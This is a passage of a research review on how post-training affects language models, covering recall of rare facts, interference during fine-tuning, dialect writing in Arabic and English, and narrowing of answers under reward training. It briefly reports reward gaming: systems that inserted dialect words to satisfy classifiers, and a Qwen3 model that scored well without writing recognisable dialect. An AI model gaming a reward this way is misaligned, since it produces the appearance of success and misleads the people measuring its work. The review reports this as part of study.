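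That average covers much more than knowledge, including changes in length and formatting. For example, SFT on legal material made the Gemma models' answers 39% less wordy. On the group of knowledge and skills tests, SFT lowered the Llama models' scores by 4.3% and the Gemma models' by 11.3%, while the Qwen models' scores stayed stable. Most of the decline came from math and code, so scores on the group's factual recall tests, PopQA and MMLU-Pro, probably fell less. DPO left scores across the group largely intact, and when used after SFT it restored part of the lost math performance.

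Thede and colleagues suggest that DPO does less damage because its training objective, unlike SFT's, ties the model to a reference copy of itself. Their result fits the PopQA scores of the Olmo 3 reasoning model, which rose during DPO. It also suggests that preference training, the stage most closely associated with alignment, may not be the main cause of forgetting. But all seven models had already been through a developer's full post-training, so the results show the effects of a second round of tuning. The first round, which starts from a base model, could have different effects.

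The researchers also replaced the legal training data with Tulu 3, a general-purpose collection of instructions and preferences. This reduced some losses and increased others. Forgetting therefore also occurs with general-purpose tuning, not only when models specialize in law or medicine. Larger models did not consistently forget less, whereas Harmon and colleagues report a modest trend in that direction.

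### Reasoning models that recall more

Some kinds of post-training appear to improve recall. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ordinary tuned models with reasoning models from the same families. The tests included 5,000 PopQA questions and a multiple-choice test on the meaning of medical codes. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 51.3% on PopQA and 77.8% on medical codes. Its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, scored 43.0% and 54.1%.

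The proposed explanation is that reasoning models reach a fact by first recalling related ones. For example, when asked directly for the capital of Poni Province, Kimi K2.5 wrongly answered "Boulounga". When prompted to recall relevant facts first, it placed the province in Burkina Faso and correctly named Gaoua. The reasoning version of the model did the same without being prompted. Across the tests, such prompts closed much of the gap between ordinary and reasoning models. With them, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 tied on PopQA at 56.9%, and the gap on medical codes shrank from 23.7 to 7.5 points. The ordinary models evidently held many facts that they failed to produce when answering directly.

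The base model matters more, however, for judging whether tuning reduces recall, and Zhang and colleagues report results for only one, Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 28.1% on PopQA when asked directly, compared with 38.6% for the reasoning model. For the ordinary tuned version, the paper gives 25.2% in one place and 30.2% in another, so it is unclear whether ordinary tuning made recall worse or better.

The base model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers gave it no examples. It scored 22.1% on the medical codes, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score that low suggests that the model had trouble with the format rather than that it lacked knowledge of the codes. The reasoning model could think at length before answering, even when the prompt asked only for a final answer. It recalled more than the base model under these conditions, but a suitable prompt might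 help the base model close some of the gap.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that reinforcement learning itself can help. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question occur near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small tuned model, on 731 questions whose subject and answer never occurred near each other and which the model had got wrong all three times it was asked. They then tested it on 208 questions about other relations. The model had also got these wrong all three times, although their subjects and answers often occurred near each other. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the 208 questions from 0% to 10.1%, whereas SFT on the same training questions raised it to only 1.0%.

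Since the training contained none of the tested facts, the model must have become better at retrieving facts it had already learned. The benefit seems to come from repeated training on its own answers. Sampling answers once, keeping the correct ones and training on them gave 2.4%, while repeating this with fresh samples gave 9.6%, nearly as much as full reinforcement learning. But the model still couldn't recall about 90% of the test facts. All of them were common in the reference text, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would recover rare facts.

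Reasoning may help less with facts that can't be inferred from related ones. Khalil and Mourad's probe included two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of them trained to reason, and both got 43% of the lake areas right. Knowing which country a lake is in narrows down its area very little. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they tested models on finding the closest shared category of two patent codes. DeepSeek-V3 was better than R1 at recalling the path when the codes were close together in the hierarchy, and R1 was better when they were further apart. The test had only 20 questions at each distance, so this result is suggestive at best.

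### The missing split by popularity

None of these four studies compares base and tuned models separately on popular and obscure subjects, so we can't tell a general loss of recall from one that is greatest for rare facts.

Suppose a base model correctly answers 40 of 50 questions about popular subjects and 20 of 50 about obscure ones, and its tuned version correctly answers 45 of the 100 in total. The tuned model may have got 30 popular and 15 obscure questions right, losing a quarter of the base model's correct answers in each group. Or it may have got 40 and 5 right, losing none on popular subjects and three quarters on obscure ones. The average is the same in both cases, but only the second would support the claim that tuning erodes rare knowledge in particular.

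A comparison of recall for common and rare facts would need to report proportional losses as well as percentage points. A fall of 10 points from 80% removes an eighth of what a model could recall, while the same fall from 20% removes half. Comparing points alone could make a severe loss of rare facts look no worse than the loss of common ones.

Most of the data needed to test this already exist. PopQA records the page views of every subject. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the base, tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-32B and had counts of how often each subject and answer occur together, but they used the counts only to choose questions for their training experiment. Breaking down all three versions' scores by those counts, with examples in the base model's prompt, would give a first answer for one family. Given how much Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 differ, the test would have to cover several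 families before anyone could generalize.

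## Why can fine-tuning damage facts it never mentions?

Post-training examples cover only a tiny part of what a model knows, so most of the facts a tuned model can no longer recall probably never appeared in its tuning data. Tuning can still damage them because a model uses the same weights for many facts, so an update that teaches it one fact can change its answer to a question about another. Researchers have studied this most closely in SFT on facts the base model did not know.

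### An experiment with known and unknown facts

Such studies first have to establish what a model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a base model each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact is "highly known" if the model's most probable answer is right every time, and "maybe known" if it is right some of the time. A fact is "weakly known" if the right answer appears only in random samples, and "unknown" if it never appears. For Google's PaLM 2-S, the founder of Science of Mind was highly known and the capital of Toledo District only maybe known.

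In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sorted simple facts this way for a small base model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. Examples include which country a place is in and which language a book is in. The researchers trained the model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on highly known facts that were not in the training data.

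In the first one or two epochs (passes through the training data), the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the untouched facts peaked at 93%. It then began to memorise the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the untouched ones fell to 78%. When the researchers trained the model on the known facts alone, it finished with 95.8% accuracy on the untouched facts, so neither learning the format nor fine-tuning itself can explain the drop. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

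Accuracy fell more on less securely known facts, dropping from about 64% to 43% on maybe-known ones. For weakly known facts, however, training on known facts alone did reduce accuracy, from roughly 16% to under 5%, while training on the mixture left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts may make harder ones less accessible, but they did not test this. If rare facts are often weakly known, filtering unknown facts out of the training data would not be enough to protect them.

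The damage also depends on how long training lasts. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoids most of the harm. Trained only on unknown facts, PaLM 2-S answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 epochs. Mixing old facts into the new training data helps only partly, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025).

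### Capacity, habit or interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. One is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. Another is that training on facts the model doesn't know teaches it to guess when it doesn't know the answer. The last is interference, in which learning about one thing disturbs what the model has stored about similar things.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from parts of real city names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If capacity or a general habit of answering were the cause, both kinds of name should do similar damage, since the number of new facts and the form of the questions were the same.

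Fine-tuning on a million new facts lowered accuracy on untouched real places by 39 points when the facts used city-like names and by no more than 4 when they used random identifiers, although the model learned all the new facts in both cases. With 10,000 new facts, the drop was 10.3 points for city-like names, 7.2 when the researchers replaced one piece of each name with a random one, 3.8 when they replaced two, and 2.1 for random identifiers. The kinds of name that did more damage also had internal representations closer to those of real cities in the base model, so the similarity existed before any fine-tuning.

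This is strong evidence against a simple capacity limit, at least for a million short facts, but weaker evidence against the habit explanation. A model could learn to guess only when a name looks like an identifier, which would not affect its answers about real cities. Interference and a narrow habit of guessing about city-like names would produce similar results here.

### How learning about Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

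Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with an associative memory, a simple model of storage that links each subject to its answer. The network represents each subject as a list of numbers, called its key. To answer a question, it combines the key with the stored links, which gives every possible answer a score, and outputs the answer with the highest. Similar subjects have similar keys, so a change to the links for one also affects the other. If all keys have length 1, a single training step has this effect:

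change in an answer's score for Milan = change in its score for Bergadena × overlap between the two keys.

Suppose that for Milan, Italy scores 3.0 and Greece 2.0, and that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 2. If the overlap is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1.4 to 3.4, and the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.4, it rises only to 2.8, and Italy still wins. (These numbers are invented, and Italy's score stays fixed for simplicity.)

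Thousands of new facts push the scores in many directions. Much of this cancels out, but the remainder tends to grow with the number of facts and their overlap with the old one. In the researchers' approximation, an old fact becomes more likely to be lost as this ratio falls:

*m* / (*η* √(*S* / *d*)).

Here *m* is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival (1.0 for Milan above); *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update; *S* is the sum of the squared overlaps; and *d* is the number of entries in a key. The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but country names repeat in the experiments. The researchers therefore use it only to predict which facts are damaged more, not how much they are damaged.

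If a model has seen a fact only a few times, the right answer's lead *m* may be small enough for a slight disturbance to overturn it. We would therefore expect worse losses for rare facts. The larger drop for maybe-known facts fits this prediction, but the experiments sorted facts by how reliably the model recalled them, not by how often they appeared in pretraining, so they don't test the effect of rarity directly.

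The answers in the new facts may matter as well as their subjects. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that when the new answers all come from a group that the old facts don't use, early training shifts the representations of all the old facts towards that group. Recall of the old facts collapses, then partly recovers once the model has learned the new facts individually. Smaller changes specific to each fact continue to accumulate and cause a slow, lasting decline.

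In OLMo 2 1B, an open base model, recall recovered after training on invented people with random attributes, but not after training on real products and their makers. This is probably because a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stays useful. Subtracting a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, so much of this loss was suppression.

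Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the answers made little difference. City-like names caused drops of 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented ones or random labels. But they compared the models after training, so they might have missed a temporary collapse like the one Palit and colleagues observed.

### Self-distillation and partial freezing

If new facts cause damage by changing the scores of old answers, penalizing those changes should help. Self-distillation adds such a penalty. The researchers first train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the format, and keep a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then train on the full mixture with a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to the teacher's.

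They also tried updating only some of the weights. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and, in many accounts, store much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Training | New facts learned | Untouched known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
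| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation cut the drop from about 15 points to 2 and barely affected the learning of new facts. Updating only the attention layers prevented nearly all of the drop, but the model learned almost no new facts, which is acceptable if the aim is to teach a format or a style. The paper is inconsistent on this remedy, because an appendix says that limiting updates to the attention weights is not enough and that only one of their four parts should change.

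Penalties on the weights themselves worked less well, and the best of several left accuracy on untouched facts at 83.4%. The penalty on outputs needs to cover only the most probable answers. In an experiment with 10,000 city-like names, applying it to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced the drop in accuracy from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens made no difference. This supports the idea that old facts are lost when a plausible wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.

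Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They measured the model's recall of 229 highly known facts, and used another model to judge how often its answers to 200 instructions were better than reference answers.

| Model | Facts right at the end | Change from peak (points) | Change from base (points) | Answers preferred |
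|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | – | – | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | −7.4 | −2.6 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | −1.7 | +3.1 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | −0.9 | +4.3 | 47.2% |

The measured loss depends heavily on the baseline. The peak of 86.9% came in the third epoch of ordinary SFT, when the model had learned the format and had not yet lost many facts. After ordinary SFT, the model scored only 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six questions that could be chance. The test questions also came from facts in the Alpaca examples, so the training may have mentioned some of them. The experiment is better evidence that long training undoes an early gain than that instruction tuning leaves a model knowing less than it did at the start.

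### Training on obscure facts

Even facts that the model saw in pretraining can do harm when used for fine-tuning, if the model learned them poorly. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) showed this with PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations. The researchers made two training sets with the same answers (USA, soccer and actor), one about popular subjects and one about obscure ones. The test questions all had other answers. The model trained on obscure subjects answered 37.4% of them correctly, compared with 44.5% for the model trained on popular subjects. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of test subjects, and the gap widened as the researchers included less popular ones.

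The researchers argue that obscure examples teach the model a shortcut. If a model has learned little about Edwin Wallock, it can lower its training error by answering "actor" to any question about an occupation. It then attends less to names in general, including those it has learned more about. In a simplified one-layer model, the researchers proved that this can suppress facts that are still in the weights, starting with weakly stored ones. Examples about popular subjects shift attention back to the name. Training on a random half of the data, which included both obscure and popular subjects, worked almost as well as training on the popular half.

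Both models still did better than the base model, which scored 20.1% with no examples in its prompt. The result shows that some training data brings out less of a model's rare knowledge than other data does, not that tuning reduced recall.

The best-known facts aren't always the best training data either. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained Llama 3 8B on separate sets of 1,920 questions, grouped by how often the base model answered them correctly. On facts that the base model got right at most a quarter of the time, the fine-tuned model scored 24.3% after training on the best-known facts and 40.1% after training on other poorly known ones. Training on moderately known facts gave the best results overall, and training on completely unknown facts gave the worst.

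### Matching the training answers to the model's knowledge

Another approach is to remove from the training answers whatever the base model doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stick to What You Know* with a method called Recall Rewrite. A second model splits each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

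The researchers applied this to 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, and trained Qwen3 4B on the result. The base model's knowledge already covered 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original answers got 36.0% of its claims right. Recall Rewrite raised this to 56.2%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 and the number of correct claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

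This is an improvement for someone who wants to avoid false statements, but it may be a loss for someone looking for rare knowledge, because the tuned model offers about half as many true facts. Most refusals were about people the ordinary model had made things up about, though those answers could also contain some true claims.

Another test varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. The model refused 214 of the biographies after training on only known claims, but 13 after training on half known and half unknown claims. So training on unknown claims does seem to teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, even if interference better explains why it starts getting familiar facts wrong.

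### From small experiments to full pipelines

In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for dozens of epochs on a set of facts, half of which were chosen because the model did not know them. Real instruction data contains fewer unknown claims. About a fifth of the claims in Open Assistant are unknown to a 4-billion-parameter model, and the share is probably smaller for larger models. The 15-point drop is therefore not an estimate of what a commercial model loses. But brief training can damage even a large model. Ye and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 40.8% after one epoch on 1,920 unknown facts, compared with 54.9% after training on facts it knew moderately well.

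Most of these experiments also stop after SFT, and later stages can change the outcome. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, later training made the model more cautious and slightly more informative overall. Becker and colleagues tested its published stages on the same biographies. The SFT version made 4,638 correct claims and refused 9 times. After DPO, the model made 5,230 correct claims and refused 200 times, and after reinforcement learning it made 4,860 and refused 229 times.

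The KL penalty in RLHF resembles self-distillation, so some pipelines may already limit interference somewhat. However, the penalty keeps the model close to the SFT version, which may have lost facts itself. Nobody has shown that interference caused the losses in the tuned Gemma 3 models.

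## Do tuned models stop writing in dialects?

When a user writes in Egyptian Arabic, a model may get every fact right but reply in formal Arabic instead of the user's dialect. Several tuned models reply in formal Arabic far more often than their base models do. But at least one tuned model writes more dialect than its base model, and the base models tested on regional English wrote almost no dialect.

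### Scoring understanding and writing

A model's understanding of a dialect is easier to test than its ability to write in it. A researcher can have the model translate the dialect into English, carry out a request written in it, or answer a question about a conversation between its speakers.

Writing is harder to score because countless different replies could all be good Egyptian Arabic. Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, used two classifiers to score replies in the dialects of eight countries, from Morocco to Kuwait. The first estimates how far a text departs from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that people learn at school and nobody speaks natively. The second estimates the probability that the text comes from the right country. The score is their product:

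dialect score = dialectness × probability of the right country.

A reply with a dialectness of 0.8 and a 0.5 probability of being in Egyptian Arabic scores 0.4. A reply in pure standard Arabic scores 0 regardless of the second classifier's estimate.

The score doesn't measure sense or fluency, so a jumble of Egyptian slang could score well. It can also be too low, because neighbouring dialects share many sentences, and a good Syrian reply may lose points if it is equally good Jordanian. Because of these problems, Robinson and colleagues also had native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic rate some of the replies.

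### Arabic before and after tuning

AL-QASIDA tested nine models in late 2024, including three base models and their tuned versions. When the prompt was in dialect, the base version of Cohere's Command-R+ and both versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, followed by the base version of Command-R. The tuned Command models and GPT-4o usually scored lower. When models failed, they mostly wrote standard Arabic rather than the wrong dialect. One researcher needed 14 turns to get GPT-4o to chat in Egyptian Arabic.

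The tuned models did understand the dialects. They translated from dialect into English better than from English into dialect, but that alone is weak evidence, since most models write English better than any other language. More convincingly, native speakers found that tuned Command-R+ and GPT-4o usually did what a dialect prompt requested, in fluent Arabic, but mostly not in the right dialect. They rated the more dialectal replies no lower for fluency, so a lack of skill doesn't seem to explain why the models wrote so little dialect. Robinson and colleagues suggest that post-training contributes to this, because human-labelled Arabic data is typically in the standard language and newly written examples tend to sound official.

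*MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026* (Gaber, Allam and colleagues, 2026) gives exact scores for three base models and their tuned versions on the same kind of prompt. One of the three, Fanar, was built for Arabic, and the other two are general-purpose.

| Dialect | Fanar 9B: base | tuned | Qwen3 8B: base | tuned | Llama 3.1 8B: base | tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
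| Moroccan | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Syrian | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Saudi | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Palestinian | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The tuned versions of Fanar and Qwen3 scored less than a quarter as high as their base models on Egyptian Arabic, whereas tuning raised Llama's score by half. As with rare facts, the effect depends on how the developer tuned the model. The absolute drops are small for Saudi and Palestinian Arabic, but the base models scored at most 0.20 on those dialects, so their scores had little room to fall.

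A base model can score high without writing the dialect well, because it continues text in the style of its prompt. A prompt in Egyptian Arabic tends to bring out more Egyptian Arabic, whether or not it answers the user. In AL-QASIDA, raters scored the base version of Command-R+ above the tuned version for dialect, partly because the base version copied the prompt, but gave it low marks for fluency and for doing what the user wanted. (The automatic score leaves out copied text.) Gaber and colleagues did not have anyone rate the unadapted base models' fluency, so Fanar's 0.72 may include a lot of text that no Egyptian would write.

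The base models' advantage also disappears when the user asks in English for a reply in dialect. The three base models in the table scored 0.03 or less on these requests, and their tuned versions scored at most 0.07. In AL-QASIDA, GPT-4o was the only model to exceed 0.13 on such requests, and it did so for only half of the dialects.

Gaber and colleagues entered every prompt without a chat template, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the tuned models' lower scores.

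Dialects also remain harder for models in general. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) covers 13 countries and reports that models do worse in dialect than in standard Arabic on cultural questions, translation and writing.

### Bringing the dialect out of a tuned model

A tuned model that writes standard Arabic by default may still be able to write a dialect. When Robinson and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt for tuned Command-R+, its dialect scores rose for both kinds of request and every type of text they tested.

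Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, changed the model's internal states instead. They took up to 12,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in a dialect and one in standard Arabic. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the model's average internal state at one layer. For each pair, they subtracted the standard Arabic state from the dialect state, then averaged the differences to get a list of numbers that represents the shift from standard Arabic to the dialect. While the model wrote the first 30 tokens of a reply, they added a multiple of this list to its state at that layer. The table shows the dialect scores of two tuned Arabic models for prompts written in dialect.

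| Model and dialect | No intervention | Explicit request for the dialect | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar, Egyptian | 0.018 | 0.383 | 0.384 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 0.025 | 0.345 | 0.410 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 0.006 | 0.158 | 0.044 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.631 | 0.512 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.518 | 0.310 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 0.094 | 0.260 | 0.156 |
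| ALLaM, Saudi | 0.036 | 0.194 | 0.124 |

Neither method changes the weights, so tuned Fanar must still hold much of what it needs to write Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. In most cases, asking for the dialect worked at least as well as steering. Steering also produced some dialect from prompts in standard Arabic, but the scores were low, at 0.215 for ALLaM in Egyptian and 0.059 for Fanar. Changing only the few internal units most closely associated with a dialect had no effect with these prompts, which suggests that the model represents a dialect across many units.

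Steering made Fanar's Moroccan replies sound more Moroccan, but native speakers rated them lower overall. Their average rating, which covered fluency, coherence and dialect, fell from 3.0 to 2.7 out of 5. Ratings of Fanar's Egyptian replies rose from 3.5 to 3.9 with steering.

Elozeiri and colleagues say models default to standard Arabic because the training data contains too little dialect text, but they tested no base models. A shortage could explain the weak Saudi results, since Fanar's base model also scored only 0.20 there. It doesn't explain the Egyptian results well, because the same base model scored 0.72 on Egyptian. For Egyptian, post-training is probably the main reason standard Arabic became the default.

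Further training can also restore a model's ability to write in dialect. Gaber and colleagues adapted 12 models for a 2026 contest at VarDial, a workshop on dialects and closely related languages. They pretrained base models further on dialect text, then fine-tuned them on instructions, nearly all of which were translation tasks. They gave already tuned models only the fine-tuning. The table compares base and already tuned models after training on 30% of the data, using prompts in dialect. Where the researchers tried two ways of ordering a base model's pretraining text, the table shows the better result.

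| Model | Egyptian, from base | Egyptian, from tuned | Moroccan, from base | Moroccan, from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

The researchers conclude that adapted tuned models beat adapted base models. This is true on their main measure, which averages writing from dialect prompts, writing from English prompts and translation. On writing from dialect prompts alone, Fanar's base version stayed ahead of its tuned version, and after full training it roughly matched the best adapted tuned models. Qwen3's tuned version started far behind its base version in Moroccan Arabic, at 0.08 to 0.46, but the gap vanished after adaptation. Whatever tuning had done to Qwen3's Moroccan Arabic was therefore easy to undo, although training on so much dialect may have taught the model new material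 as well as restoring the old.

Preference training can also push models towards dialect. Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues (2026), in *NUS-IDS at AMIYA/VarDial 2026*, used a dialect classifier's judgments as the preferences for reinforcement learning. But Robinson (2026), in *AMIYA Shared Task*, reports that some systems in the AMIYA contest had learned to insert dialect words at the expense of fluency or coherence.

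### Wider gaps in English, gains in other languages

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), the best-known study of alignment and English dialects, tested only models' understanding of dialects. It compared two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with four chat models built on them. For three of the four, it also tested the intermediate version that had been through SFT but not preference training.

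The models read transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain obvious clues, and they had to name the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before alignment, Llama 2 got about 5% right and Mistral about 8%, and the largest gap between dialects was about 1 point. One SFT version of Mistral improved by 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. Another improved by 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points, respectively. After alignment, the largest gap between dialects was 17.1 points. Preference training changed little.

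Tuning helped speakers of all three dialects, so these results show unequal gains rather than erosion. The inequality may predate tuning. The base models could barely play the game in any dialect, and scores that close to zero would hide any difference in how well they understood the players.

In other languages, the same chat models often improved, although their developers had focused mainly on English. Ryan and colleagues used two reading tests in nine languages. On the first, which was multiple-choice, scores improved significantly in most languages and got significantly worse in none. On the second, which required finding the answer in a passage, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four models did worse in Bengali, by between 0.8% and 12.7%.

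The SFT data probably explains much of this pattern. Tülu's developers meant to train on English, but 13.1% of the examples were in other languages, mostly because the data included conversations that ChatGPT users shared online. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English. Tülu's data had only 71 Bengali examples, and Zephyr's had none. The dialect gap could have a similar cause if the English examples were mostly in standard American English, but this is a guess because Ryan and colleagues counted languages, not dialects.

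Raters could add to the effect by marking down answers in dialect. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that reward models steer answers towards the English of white, mainstream speakers. But such a bias can affect a model only if the relevant kind of text comes up in training. Ryan and colleagues found evidence of this with Starling's reward model, which had learned from GPT-4's rankings. They used it to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of 21 countries closely matched that of Americans in a 2017 poll, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be identical. But the chat model trained with this reward ranked countries much as its base model did, presumably because such questions seldom came up in its training. Similarly, if no candidate answer is in Nigerian English, raters can't reward or punish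 it, and the SFT examples alone set the default.

Alignment changed the models' answers to opinion surveys. Ryan and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the options in 245 survey questions with the answers of people in seven countries. Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, while Llama 2 Chat agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Llama 2 already agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians and 1.4 points more than with Chinese people, and these gaps grew to 4.5 and 3.1 points in Llama 2 Chat. All the aligned models moved towards American opinion relative to these three countries, but not relative to Germany or Australia.

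### Regional English was rare from the start

Painter and colleagues measured dialect understanding and writing as they trained models in stages. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a small Gemma 3 model that Google had already tuned. They continued pretraining these models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English. They then gave one set of models ordinary SFT and another set SFT on answers that a program had rewritten with features of Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Finally, they gave both sets preference training, using DPO or one of two reinforcement learning methods.

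Some models got better at recognising varieties of English without using Indian English features in their own writing. On a test of telling British, American and generic English apart, Llama scored 38.9% at the start, 40.6% after the extra pretraining and 59.3% after ordinary SFT. Qwen3 also improved, but Gemma's score fell from 59.4% to 26.4%. At all three stages, the models' writing contained almost none of the Indian English features that a rule-based detector looked for, such as "I am understanding". These features became common only after SFT on the rewritten answers.

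The base models therefore wrote almost no Indian English by default, so ordinary SFT had almost none to remove. Even 20 million tokens of regional English did not change that. But the 25 test prompts were casual questions in more or less standard English, such as what makes a good breakfast. Given a page of Indian English, a base model might continue in the same variety, as the Arabic base models did with dialect prompts, and a tuned model might not. Painter and colleagues did not test this.

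Their experiment shows that post-training can make a model write more dialect. Excluding ties, human judges found Llama more dialectal after SFT on the rewritten answers than after ordinary instruction tuning in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English. For Australian English, the figure was 48%, no better than chance. Each variety had only two judges, and the two for Indian English agreed on just 28% of those pairs, so the 84% figure is less reliable than it looks.

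Rewarding dialect directly worked less well. The reward came from a classifier trained to spot 135 grammatical and lexical features. In Qwen3, the reinforcement learning method that most increased the rewarded features reduced independently detected dialect features from 2.34 per 1,000 tokens after SFT to 0.87. The model evidently learned to score well on the classifier without writing in a way that people would recognise as dialect.

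## Why do tuned models give fewer different answers?

A tuned model's answers to the same open question tend to vary less than a base model's. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured this in stories beginning "Once upon a time", written by the base and tuned versions of eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The tuned versions wrote much less varied stories, and in most tests the larger tuned models' stories were less varied than those of the smaller ones.

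The same narrowing could affect minority views. A view that appears in one of every 20 answers from a base model may almost never appear after tuning. One reason is that reward training can turn small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

### How reward training changes probabilities

RLHF balances the reward against the KL penalty. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the quantity to maximize as

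average reward − (1/*β*) × KL(tuned model, starting model).

The KL term is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger *β* means a weaker penalty here, although in many papers *β* is the weight of the penalty and has the opposite effect. DPO has the same objective.

If training fully succeeds, the result for each prompt is

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(*β* × reward) / *Z*,

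where *Z* is the sum of the numerators for all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a starting model expresses one view in 40% of its answers and the opposing view in 60%, and the more common view earns 1 point more reward. At *β* = 1, training multiplies the weight of the common view by exp(1), or about 2.7. The weights are then 40 and 163, so the less common view falls to 40/203, or about 20% of answers. At *β* = 3, the multiplier is about 20.

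| Share of the less common view before training | After, *β* = 1 | After, *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 3% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.3% |

At *β* = 3, training divides the odds of both views by 20, but the view that started at 5% ends up close to zero. The probability that it appears at least once in 100 samples falls from 99% to 23%.

The formula does not inherently favor common views. If the 5% view had earned the extra point instead, it would have risen to 51% at *β* = 3. If both views earn the same reward, the ratio between them stays at its starting value for any *β*, because their multipliers are equal. The narrowing therefore comes from differences in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that, in the objective as a whole, the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing the average reward, and the KL penalty only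 opposes it. Without any penalty, the best strategy is to give only answers with the highest reward.

Giving every correct answer the same reward doesn't create variety either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when a program assigns rewards this way, an unusual correct answer stays as rare relative to the usual one as it was before training. Weakening the KL penalty doesn't change that ratio.

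### From a slight majority to a reward gap

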